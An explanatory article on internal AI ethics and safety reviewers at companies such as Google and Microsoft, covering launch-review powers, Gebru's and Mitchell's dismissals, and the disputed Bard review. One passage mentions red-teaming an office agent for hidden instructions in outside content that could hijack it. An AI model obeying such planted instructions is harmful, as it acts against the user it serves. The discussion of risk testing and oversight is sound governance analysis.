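# Internal ethics and safety reviewers at AI developers: their power over releases, and the cases where they were dismissed

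## What an internal reviewer does and what powers the role can carry

Internal reviewers at AI developers are employees whose job includes judging the ethical or safety risks of a model, product or research paper before its release. Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all employed them, under headings such as responsible AI, AI ethics, or trust and safety. Some can stop a launch, but most can only advise, and all of them can be removed by the company whose plans they judge. Since 2020, several of these companies have dismissed reviewers or broken up their teams, each time raising the same doubt about how far employees can act as a check on their employer.

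### From development to release

Engineers train a model on large amounts of text, images or other data. Product teams then build the model into something people use, such as a chat assistant or an image generator. A product manager decides what the product will do and when it will come out, and lawyers check whether it complies with the law. Before the decision to release, the model or product goes through a set of checks called the launch review, where internal reviewers do most of their work.

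According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company's teams list what could go wrong with a system (mapping), test how often it does (measuring), and add safeguards and test again (managing). They then decide whether to release the product, and monitor it in use. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and books meetings inside a customer's office software, went through every stage. Microsoft's red team (staff who attack a system the way a hostile user would) worked with its reviewers to list the main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content that could hijack the agent. The product team ran its own tests and added safeguards, such as asking the user's permission before the agent sends or changes anything. Customers in an early-access programme got Cowork in late March 2026, and general release followed in June.

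Developers often launch a product in stages. A reviewer who loses the argument over an early preview may get another chance before general release, this time with evidence from real users, but by then customers are also waiting for the product.

Models and products can have separate reviews. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves the release of models. Applications go through central expert risk reviews and several forums of their own. The reviews are separate because a model that behaves acceptably in a tool for programmers may need different safeguards in an app for teenagers.

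Executives and the board oversee this work. Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer lead a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly, and a board committee hears regularly from the responsible AI leaders. Bodies like these can set policy, but they cannot look at every launch, so people much lower in the company have to settle nearly all the reviews. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, roughly ten per working day, and more than 450 further reviews of what it calls sensitive uses.

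The product team usually starts the review. At Microsoft, the team answers a short set of factual questions, and software assigns requirements according to the risk. A case counts as a sensitive use if the foreseeable use or misuse of the system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Since 2025, a separate programme has also advised teams on new kinds of AI while they are still building them. This is early for the industry. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) heard from ethics staff whose product colleagues thought about these risks only at the very end of development.

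### Three jobs that go by one name

News reports often say "safety team" or "ethics team" of people who do quite different work.

A reviewer who checks a product for harm to users has to know who those users are and the setting in which they rely on it. While Microsoft was preparing Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, staff worried that it would use unreliable sources or fail to ask for a missing detail. For example, a user who mentions a sore calf may not think to add that he has just taken a long-haul flight. The remedy for such problems is usually a change to the product.

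Tests for catastrophic risk focus on what a model could help a malicious user do. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), testers check the company's most advanced models for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out destructive cyberattacks, and rate each ability low, medium, high or critical. A model rates "high" on weapons if, for example, it gives meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education in developing and delivering a known weapon. These ratings make it easier to set release rules. Models rated low or medium may be released with the usual safeguards, while those rated high or critical need further review and mitigation first. Microsoft has no thresholds yet for loss of control or harmful manipulation, although it tracks both. A separate, wider programme covers risks that depend on culture, local law and how people use a product.

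Ethics researchers may study questions unconnected to any launch, such as how language models treat different groups of people, and publish what they find. Their findings can still affect launch reviews indirectly. For example, Google's researchers studied how generative AI manipulates people, and Google later added harmful manipulation to the abilities it tests its models for. But the role of researcher does not in itself give someone a say over a launch, and the employer may want to review a paper before it is published.

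One person can do more than one of these jobs, but the jobs are separate. A developer can close its ethics research group and still hold every new model to a strict weapons test. It can also keep both while nobody with authority reviews how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

### Advice, sign-off, veto and override

An advisory review produces findings that the decision-maker may set aside. A sign-off is an approval required before a launch. A veto is the power to stop a launch that others want, and an override is a decision by someone more senior to launch despite a reviewer's objection. Companies do not always use these words, and "mandatory" is especially ambiguous. It may mean only that the product team must go through the review, after which the team can ignore the findings.

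In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a voice assistant for teenagers on a Monday. The Wednesday before, a reviewer finds that in 30 of 200 long test conversations, the assistant stopped referring users to a crisis line when they spoke of self-harm. Engineers need three weeks to fix the fault. The product manager has booked a launch event and thinks the test conversations were unrealistically long.

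If the review is advisory, the manager in charge of a release can read the reviewer's findings, disagree, and launch anyway without breaking any rule. His superiors may never hear about the disagreement unless the reviewer tells them.

If the launch needs her sign-off, she withholds it and the launch doesn't happen on Monday. The product manager can then bargain with her or ask the vice-president in charge of them both to override her. If he bargains, he might offer to cap conversations at twenty minutes until the fix is ready, and she might accept that.

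If she has a veto instead, the launch will go ahead on Monday unless she stops it. She stops it, and the outcome is the same as if she had withheld a required sign-off, but she has to act in her own name and against colleagues who have been working towards the launch for months.

If the company allows overrides, the vice-president can reverse the reviewer's refusal or veto, and the assistant comes out on Monday. For the teenagers who use it, this is no better than if the reviewer could only advise. But someone more senior in the company has had to make the decision and can later be asked about it.

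Suppose instead that the reviewer gets access to the finished assistant only on Sunday night and has found nothing by Monday morning. If the launch requires her sign-off, it waits for her. If she has a veto, the launch goes ahead because she has no grounds yet for using it. It also goes ahead if her review is advisory. A veto protects users only against faults that a reviewer has had time to find and is willing to fight over, even though it sounds like the strongest of these powers. Much therefore depends on whether a launch goes ahead by default or waits for approval.

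The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, requires developers that sign the code to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. If a developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. But the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether to proceed.

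Microsoft's procedure for catastrophic risk is similar. The staff who test the model advise, and their results go with a recommendation to the executives in charge of AI governance, or to their delegates. The executives hold the sign-off. Microsoft also commits to pausing development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. That commitment is firm, but it takes effect only once somebody has concluded that the safeguards fall short, and the executives who approve the release also judge whether the case for it is sound.

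Ahlawat and colleagues found that the companies with the most settled practices required sign-offs at lower levels. These companies had several checkpoints before a release and assigned specific people to approve each stage, alongside the reviews for privacy, security and accessibility.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports on a workshop where several groups of practitioners called for a veto that no other consideration could overrule, available at many levels, from individual employees to investors and board members. Such a veto is appealing because an override can make any weaker power ineffective. But one person's mistaken finding could hold up a useful product indefinitely, and among ten reviews a day some findings will be mistaken. Making every launch wait for a specialist would also take a great many specialists, which is a fair argument for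 sorting launches by risk first and making only the dangerous ones wait.

### Four questions about any reviewer's power

Two reviewers can have the same formal sign-off power but differ greatly in what they can do with it. Most of the difference depends on the answers to four questions.

- Who decides when a reviewer objects? A product manager whose own success depends on the launch date has an obvious reason to find the objection weak. An executive further up can weigh the launch against the company's reputation, but may have promised the same date to investors.

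- Who else learns of an override? If only the reviewer and one vice-president know, the override costs the vice-president very little. It costs more if the board or the public will hear of it. Google published a report alongside its Gemini 3 model on how it had tested the model for severe risks and why it judged the release safe. Outsiders can learn of an internal disagreement from such a report only if the company chooses to include it.

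- Who can remove the reviewer? A central team sits outside the product groups and serves the whole company, so it does not answer to the manager whose launch it delays. A reviewer inside a product group hears of plans sooner, but may depend on that same manager for the next promotion. Microsoft promises employees who raise concerns that it will protect them from retaliation, meaning punishment for having raised them, and in some places the law adds protection of its own.

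- How much time and access does the reviewer get? Five days may be enough to find a fault and are seldom enough to mend one. Access matters as much. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, the team first ran the model with its safety filters switched off, and saw harmful pictures that a tester with only the finished product might have missed. Its tests for catastrophic risk go further: testers retrain the model or connect it to other tools to bring out everything it can do.

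### How reviewers leave

In a dismissal, the company ends a person's employment, usually for a stated reason such as conduct or performance, while in a resignation the employee ends it. The two can be hard to tell apart when an employee says she will leave unless the company meets certain conditions, and the company replies that it accepts her resignation with immediate effect. In a redundancy, or layoff in American usage, the company abolishes a post without finding fault with the person in it. When a company dissolves a team, its members may keep their jobs and continue parts of the work elsewhere in the organisation.

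The evidence needed to assess suspected retaliation depends on whether the reviewer was dismissed, was made redundant or resigned. For a dismissal, it helps to know how soon it followed the objection and how the company treated others who did what the reviewer is accused of. A redundancy is harder to interpret because companies cut reviewers along with other staff in bad years, so the most useful evidence is whether reviewers were cut at a higher rate. Several of the 26 people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed in 2023 lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study and some after their interviews. Another was informally continuing, as a volunteer, some of the work of a senior colleague whom the company had laid off. A reviewer may resign in protest or for a better offer, and outsiders can only guess at the reason unless the reviewer explains it.

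The effect of dissolving a safety team depends on who, if anyone, takes over its powers. The change may be small if launches still need a safety approval and someone with the time and knowledge to give it has taken over the job. If the company has dropped the approval step, launches that would once have waited for it now go ahead, even if every member of the old team still works there.

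## Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, 2020 to 2021

Google ended the employment of Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team with her, in February 2021. Their dispute with the company began over an academic paper about large language models, the kind of AI that now runs chat assistants. Neither had tried to block a product.

### A team that worked by persuasion

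Mitchell joined Google from Microsoft in 2016 and formed a small ethics research team in late 2017. Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. She had just published a study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT on software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The study found that products from companies including IBM and Microsoft, Gebru's employer at the time, were nearly always right about white men but often wrong about Black women.

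By late 2020 the team had about a dozen members, including sociologists and anthropologists. Both leaders reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran AI researcher. Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of Google Research, and Jeff Dean, who ran the research division, ranked above him.

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes a team that mainly did research and had to rely on persuasion to influence products. In one case, a member noticed that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. A quiet chat with someone on the Gmail project led to further conversations, and Google removed gendered pronouns from the feature. The team also helped persuade Google to limit the face recognition service it sold to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs far more freely.

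Gebru and Mitchell's team influenced products without relying on a sign-off or a veto. Product teams listened because the two leaders were well known in their field and because the team made itself useful. Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for a safeguard when nobody would spare an engineer. In 2019, she, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, short documents that record where a model works well and where it fails. Google's cloud division adopted them, and the system cards that developers now publish with new models follow the same idea.

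The Ethical AI team relied on persuasion, which failed whenever the people it needed to persuade lost interest. Mitchell said of her early years that "people really appreciated what I was saying, and then nothing happened". In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Ethical AI, and a product manager led the discussion of ethics. If the team's approval had been required, it would have had to be included eventually.

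### Google's review of research papers

The team could not block Google's products, but Google could block the team's papers, because its researchers needed approval before submitting to a conference or journal. Many researchers saw this as a check for trade secrets. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

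In June 2020, Google added a further check for research on what it called sensitive topics. Google told researchers on internal pages to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up any of dozens of subjects, according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Some subjects, like the oil industry and home security, had little to do with AI ethics, but others covered much of what an ethics team would study, including face analysis, the sorting of people by race or gender, and bias in Google's own services.

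Company reviewers asked for softer treatment of Google's technology in at least three papers. A senior manager told researchers studying recommendation systems, the software that picks the next video on YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation and political polarisation. The published version instead says that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness.

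Another of the three papers showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. In February 2021, its co-author Nicholas Carlini complained to hundreds of colleagues about changes Google's lawyers had made to it. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reported that the lawyers changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and required the deletion of references to Google technology and the finding about copyrighted text. Google replied that it had no objection to the topic and had corrected inaccurate legal terms. Correcting legal terms may explain some of the changes in wording, but it is a weak reason for removing a result.

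### The disputed paper

In September 2020, Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more members of the Google team.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues review earlier work, without new experiments, and ask whether language models were becoming too large. Between 2019 and early 2021, the largest models grew from 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.6 trillion.

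The paper starts with the environmental effects of training large language models. It cites an earlier estimate that one elaborate training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. Bender and colleagues argue that wealthy companies and their customers get most of the benefit from these models, while climate change does the most harm to people whose languages the models barely cover, such as speakers of Dhivehi in the Maldives.

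"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" next objects to the training data. Text from the internet overrepresents young people and people in rich countries, and filtering can worsen the imbalance, so a larger collection is not necessarily more representative. A larger collection is also harder to inspect, and if nobody has recorded its contents, nobody can find the racist or misogynistic material in it and correct for its effects. The paper recommends collecting only as much text as a developer can properly document.

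The title comes from their view that a language model, like a parrot, strings words together "without any reference to meaning", using probabilities learned from its training text. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may then trust the text too much. Extremists could use a model to fill a message board with apparent sympathisers. A fluent but wrong translation can also do serious harm. Israeli police, for example, arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

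Language models have since become far more capable than the comparison with a parrot suggests. But the arguments about energy and undocumented data do not depend on that comparison, and few specialists found any of this shocking in 2020. One academic who read the submitted version called it "middle of the road". Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, pointed out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had also discussed bias and energy use. Kahn also noted that Google had much at stake, because its language model BERT helped to power its search engine and ran best on chips available only through Google's cloud service.

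### Two weeks in November and December 2020

Gebru and her co-authors submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day, according to Vice. They then submitted it to a conference on fairness in computing. Gebru had told Dean in October what she was writing, and he had replied that he would learn from reading it. She had also told the communications department.

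On 19 November, the day before Gebru's holiday began, Kacholia called her into a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. She said product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but did not name them.

Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru rather than send it to her. Bengio read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. By Gebru's account, the document contained complaints that the paper treated some topics casually and painted too bleak a picture, but it proposed no specific changes. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply, in which she asked how she might revise the paper, and sent it to Kacholia on 27 November. On 30 November Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn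 the paper or removed the names.

Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday 1 December. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave after taking time to prepare her team.

Gebru sent the second email to an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI research group and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. She described the order to retract the paper, accused the company of silencing marginalised people, and told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". She also suggested finding ways to put pressure on Google from outside.

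On the evening of 2 December, one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to Gebru's conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". As a reason, she cited parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list, calling them "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

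### Resignation or dismissal

Google says Gebru resigned. Dean told staff on 3 December that she had set conditions for staying, including the names of everyone consulted about the paper, and had said she would work towards a leaving date if they were not met. "We accept and respect her decision to resign," he wrote. He added that reviewers had received one day's notice when Google required two weeks, and that the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

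Gebru says Google fired her. She had set conditions for staying and offered to discuss "a last date" after her holiday, but the company cut off her account before she returned. Her manager, Bengio, did not know of any resignation. Vice reported that California law treats a worker who gives notice of a future leaving date as fired if her employer ends the job immediately.

The term "resignation" has some basis because Gebru had offered to leave, but only at a later date and only if Google refused her terms. Google chose the date, and Kacholia justified it by citing Gebru's conduct, as an employer would when explaining a dismissal. Who made the decisions matters more than the term. Kacholia and Dean had decided to reject the paper, Gebru complained to Kacholia about that decision, and the same two executives ended her employment without going through her manager.

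The complaint about short notice is questionable. According to figures published by staff who defended Gebru, 41 per cent of earlier paper approvals came after the deadline. Dean's objection to the science was stronger. In April 2021 he and other Google researchers published a recalculation that put the emissions of that elaborate training procedure at about one eighty-eighth of the earlier estimate. But authors normally address such an objection by revising, and Gebru had asked how to revise. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

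It is still unclear who first wanted the paper stopped, or whether Gebru would have lost her job over the paper alone. For two years she had challenged managers over their treatment of women and Black employees. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some colleagues avoided discussions with her. Google said managers had kept their feedback vague because they feared she would spread it around the company. Gebru got little chance to work through her managers' objections to the paper, although others at Google said researchers could usually do so.

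When the paper appeared in March 2021, it listed only Mitchell from the Google team's remaining staff, under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and the affiliation "The Aether". Mitchell said through her lawyer that Google had ordered her to remove her real name. Bender (2021) credited the three unlisted co-authors, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a talk that September.

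### Mitchell's search of her email

Mitchell said publicly that she believed racism and sexism were behind Gebru's removal. She then wrote a script to collect notes from her company email that she had kept on incidents of apparent discrimination. Google's security software detected the activity. On 20 January 2021 the company said it had suspended her access while it investigated.

Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential business documents and "private data of other employees" (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Mitchell replied on Twitter that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and the "problematic firing of Dr. Gebru". The Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, had said when she was suspended that it was concerned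 about retaliation.

Google's case against Mitchell was stronger than its case against Gebru, because most large companies forbid employees to copy confidential files out of their systems. But an employee who suspects discrimination has few other ways to keep the evidence. Gebru had lost access to her account overnight, and Mitchell had good reason to expect the same. Whether Google was also retaliating against Mitchell depends on how it treats employees who copy files for reasons that don't embarrass the company.

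### The reaction inside and outside Google

By 15 December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's removal, according to MIT Technology Review's interview with her (2020). The following day, her former team sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a list of demands. According to NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020), the team wanted Google to rehire Gebru at a higher level, have Dean apologize, remove Kacholia from the team's chain of command, and not punish anyone who had supported Gebru.

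They got part of this. On 18 February 2021 Google put its ten responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering and one of the company's most senior Black executives. Kacholia no longer oversaw the ethics researchers, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune. But Croak reported to Dean, so the teams were still under an executive who had rejected the paper. Dean announced that an internal review of Gebru's exit was complete and said he was sorry that the company had not handled it "with more sensitivity", but Google did not reinstate her.

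Google dismissed Mitchell on a Friday, the day after Croak's appointment. At a staff meeting the same day, research executives promised to change the review of papers by the end of June. Dean conceded that the sensitive topics check "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. A questionnaire would sort projects by risk, and most papers would need no extra vetting. But a Google source told Simonite that the new guidance meant more involvement by lawyers and product teams in work on sensitive or commercially important subjects. The people with the most to lose from a critical paper would therefore have a larger role in reviewing it.

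Several people left. David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned over its treatment of Gebru, and Bengio left for Apple after 14 years. Google said that it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more. Ethical AI had never been its only safeguard, but Google lost a group that product teams did not control and that was willing to tell them unwelcome things.

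Academics outside Google risked less by protesting than its employees did. The organisers of the fairness conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and some researchers refused to review papers from its AI division. Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. He had applied in December 2020, when he still considered the Ethical AI team a strong example of what researchers could do inside a company. Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pichai with questions. In May 2021 Dean admitted that Google had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. The same month, the company announced that large language models would play a bigger part in its search engine and voice assistant.

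### Blake Lemoine

Google's dismissal of Blake Lemoine in July 2022 had little in common with the earlier cases. Lemoine was an engineer who tested LaMDA, a conversational language model, for discriminatory and hateful speech, and while doing so he came to believe that it was sentient. Google's managers investigated the claim and rejected it, as did most outside experts. The company put him on leave in June, shortly before he took his case to the Washington Post and published transcripts of his conversations with the model. It then dismissed him for breaching its employment and data security policies. His case is poor evidence of how Google treated reviewers with unwelcome findings, because he had clearly disclosed confidential material and was not trying to stop a launch over the kinds of speech he was hired to test for.

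Gebru and Mitchell responded in the Washington Post that they had warned Google about this. They had predicted in their paper that people would see a mind behind fluent text.

### Gebru and Mitchell since then

Soon after leaving, Gebru told MIT Technology Review that ethics researchers could still do useful work inside companies if they had labour and whistleblower protections and if outsiders oversaw their employers. She thought that without these they risked serving as a "fig leaf". By mid-2021 she could not imagine returning to the industry soon. That December, a year to the day after her exit, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is funded by charitable foundations so that no AI company can decide what it publishes. Alex Hanna, who had sent the team's demands to Pichai, left Google to join her in 2022.

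Mitchell returned to industry in 2021, joining Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, where she became chief ethics scientist. She and Gebru have continued to argue that the most urgent harms come from what companies are already doing. When thousands of people called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, they and their published co-authors replied that regulators should instead make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Gebru has since criticised the effort to build AI that can do everything, and prefers systems with a defined purpose that engineers can test. In 2025 Mitchell and three Hugging Face colleagues argued that developers should not build fully autonomous AI agents, because the more control people give up, the greater the risks to them.

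## Google's AI Principles reviewers and the launch of Bard

Gebru and Mitchell's team had to persuade product managers, but other reviewers at Google could turn a project down. They worked in the Responsible Innovation team and on several committees, and judged projects against the AI Principles, the ethical rules Google published in June 2018. These reviewers kept some promising products off the market. In March 2023, by several accounts, two of them advised against releasing Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, but Google released it that month.

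### From Project Maven to a review team

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In spring 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to end the company's work on it, and some resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and it published the AI Principles a few days later. The principles listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that Google would not build, including weapons, and surveillance tools that violate international norms.

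The company had begun drafting an ethical charter in 2017, before the protest, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Jen Gennai, who had led user research in trust and safety, helped write it. Her company profile, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, also credits her with setting up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. The team started with about half a dozen full-time staff.

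By the end of that year, Google had completed 100 reviews. Kent Walker, its senior vice-president of global affairs, wrote that most of the projects were in line with the principles, though some reviews had led to changes in research on visual speech recognition (lip-reading software), WinBuzzer reported. Google did not publicly name the members of its review bodies, 9to5Google noted, so outsiders could not tell who had made a decision.

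### How a project went through review

A review usually began with a request, which Google encouraged employees at every level to submit through an internal website. Reviewers also looked through upcoming research papers and product ideas on their own initiative, according to Google's one-page outline, *The AI Principles Review Process*.

The reviewers first identified which principles applied to the project. They then estimated its likely benefits and harms, consulted specialists in privacy, security and fairness, and checked how Google had decided similar cases.

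From 2022, reviewers wrote up the risks under a common framework, which Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes. They calculated the size of a risk by multiplying the severity of the harm by its likelihood and frequency. They first estimated this as if the product had no safeguards, then matched each risk to a remedy. They also had to consider the harm of not launching, for example when a tool could help doctors diagnose a disease.

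The severity rating can determine the result of a review. Suppose a chatbot gives a slightly wrong recipe a thousand times a day and dangerous diving advice once a day. The two risks are equal if a reviewer rates the diving advice a thousand times worse than a wrong recipe, but the recipes hardly matter if she rates it a million times worse. Testing can't determine that number, so whoever makes the final decision on severity has a lot of influence over the conclusion.

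The reviewers then recommended tests and changes to the product, sometimes after talking to outside experts such as human rights specialists. They could approve a launch, approve it with recommendations, or ask for a more thorough rework. Most projects passed if the product team made the suggested changes.

According to the one-page outline, reviewers decided whether to pursue a project. If a project might affect several products, the decision went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior executives from product, research and business. Some divisions had their own committees. At Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other companies, four senior executives reviewed early contracts for custom AI. All four had to agree, so any one of them could hold up a deal and force the decision to a higher level.

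It is less clear which projects had to go through ethics review. Two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary outside delicate areas such as biometrics, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) states that the company reviewed all generative AI projects that year. Both accounts could be true if Google tightened the rule during 2023, or if teams had to be reviewed but could ignore the advice.

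An anonymous former employee described a much less orderly process in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. Requests arrived through an online form, part of a system called CHAOS, and staff assigned them manually. A request had no deadline unless someone mentioned a launch date, and it could go unhandled while the colleague assigned to it was away. The source said that many reviewers had no technical background and that product teams could refuse the tests reviewers asked for. Google replied that the claims were old, came from one former employee, and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

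### Products that reviewers stopped or narrowed

In 2019, Google Cloud's product review committee considered a service that would judge whether people were creditworthy. It rejected the idea because current data and technology could lead to worse outcomes for women and racial minorities, and it rejected it again in mid-2020. Meanwhile, customers were asking for custom versions, and the four executives who reviewed contracts rejected many of these requests. Google Cloud eventually paused all custom work on creditworthiness, and the pause was still in force in late 2021.

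This is good evidence that the reviewers had real power, since they held to their decision while paying customers wanted the product. In another example from 2018, the same committee proposed that Google not sell a general-purpose face recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions, and the executive council agreed. The council also had to approve the narrow celebrity-recognition service that Google eventually sold.

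The central team's influence is easier to see with Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers worried about faked photographs of real people and violent or pornographic images, so Google blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests. This disappointed employees who tried the model, especially because rival models allowed such pictures. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could reliably detect photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces. It still kept Imagen from the public in 2022, partly because early checks showed that the model favoured lighter skin and matched jobs to Western gender stereotypes.

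All these examples come from Google's own reports, which naturally feature cases where the system worked. The reports also show that several groups shared the power. Cloud's committee and the executive council made the firmest refusals, while Gennai's central team mostly advised and reviewed.

In 2021 the executive council decided that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch one without a full AI Principles review. LaMDA, the conversational model that Lemoine tested, had gone through eleven reviews by the end of 2022, and Bard ran on a version of it.

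### The Bard review

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's management reportedly declared a "code red". On 11 January 2023, Gennai and Marian Croak, the vice-president in charge of responsible AI research, published the company's latest account of its reviews in a blog post, *Responsible AI* (Croak and Gennai, 2023). Google announced Bard less than four weeks later.

In February, an employee who had tried Bard before its release wrote in an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw the message and many agreed, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. In tests, Bard had given advice on scuba diving and landing a plane that staff thought could kill someone. According to Digital Trends, Bloomberg also reported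 that managers had told ethics staff "not to get in the way" of generative AI products.

The formal review came in March. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two members of Gennai's team had recommended blocking the release because they thought Bard was not ready. According to unnamed people familiar with the process, Gennai removed that recommendation from the review document and played down the severity of the risks before the document went further. Bloomberg reported that she had overruled the evaluation. A year later, the former employee who spoke to Fox Business also alleged that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses and sent the product to leadership despite their warnings.

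Gennai agrees that she changed the document but describes the changes differently. She told the New York Times that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks that the reviewers had missed. 9to5Google noted her response to Bloomberg's report, in which she said the launch was not solely her decision. She said that she passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, and that they approved a limited launch with safeguards and disclaimers.

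These accounts conflict on whether the edited document made Bard look safer or more dangerous. Comparing the two versions would settle this, but Google has published neither. The number of accusations is weak evidence, because the three reports may share anonymous sources. There is less dispute about the recommendation. Gennai said she removed it because it did not belong in the document, and nobody has suggested that the executives received it in some other form.

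In 2021 the council decided to require a full review before any launch of a language model, and under the outlined process, reviewers can decide whether to pursue a project. Her claim that reviewers had no say over an experiment therefore depends on a preview not counting as a launch. Google had recently used "launch" more loosely. In 2022 it listed AI Test Kitchen, which let outsiders try experimental versions of LaMDA, among the "AI launches" that had needed several reviews. That counts against her claim, although Google may have treated the reviewers' opinions on AI Test Kitchen as advice too.

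Her case for a limited launch was more reasonable. Google opened Bard on 21 March 2023 to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list, and warned them that it could be inaccurate. Such a trial produces evidence that internal tests cannot. But a user who follows bad diving advice is in just as much danger during a trial, and competition made a quick expansion likely.

### One director between the reviewers and the executives

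Several people can write a risk assessment, but senior executives usually read only a short version of it. In the Bard review, Gennai decided what went into that version. She controlled the formal route from her reviewers, who had time to study the product, to the executives who could stop it, and this gave her more influence over the outcome than her title suggests.

An executive who overrides a reviewer knows about the objection. If a director has edited the objection out of the recommendation, the executive may approve the launch in good faith without realising that the people who examined the product wanted to stop it. The reviewers may not find out what the executive read, and nobody has to explain why the company rejected their advice, because the written recommendation no longer includes it.

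This matters even though the executives would probably have released Bard anyway, given the pressure from ChatGPT and the thousands of employees who had already seen the internal warning. If the executives had seen the recommendation, they would at least have had to explicitly overrule their own specialists, and some might have asked for another month.

There is a good argument for having one senior person speak for the reviewers. Executives are busy, and a director who helped write the company's principles can get a meeting that two junior reviewers cannot. She can also drop weak objections, so that leaders take the remaining ones seriously. Nearly 7,000 people saw the February message and the launch still went ahead, which shows how little many people can achieve without such a person. The source who accused Gennai of editing the review also said that many reviewers did not understand the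 technology, and if that is true, someone needed to correct their work.

But a senior person helps reviewers only if she agrees with their objection. Gennai may have persuaded executives to consider Bard's risks, perhaps even more risks than her reviewers had found, but the reviewers' advice not to launch went no further than her. Google's other decisions suggest that a committee can also get executives to listen. Executives accepted the Cloud committee's proposal on face recognition, and the requirement that four people agree on a contract protected an objection raised by any one of them.

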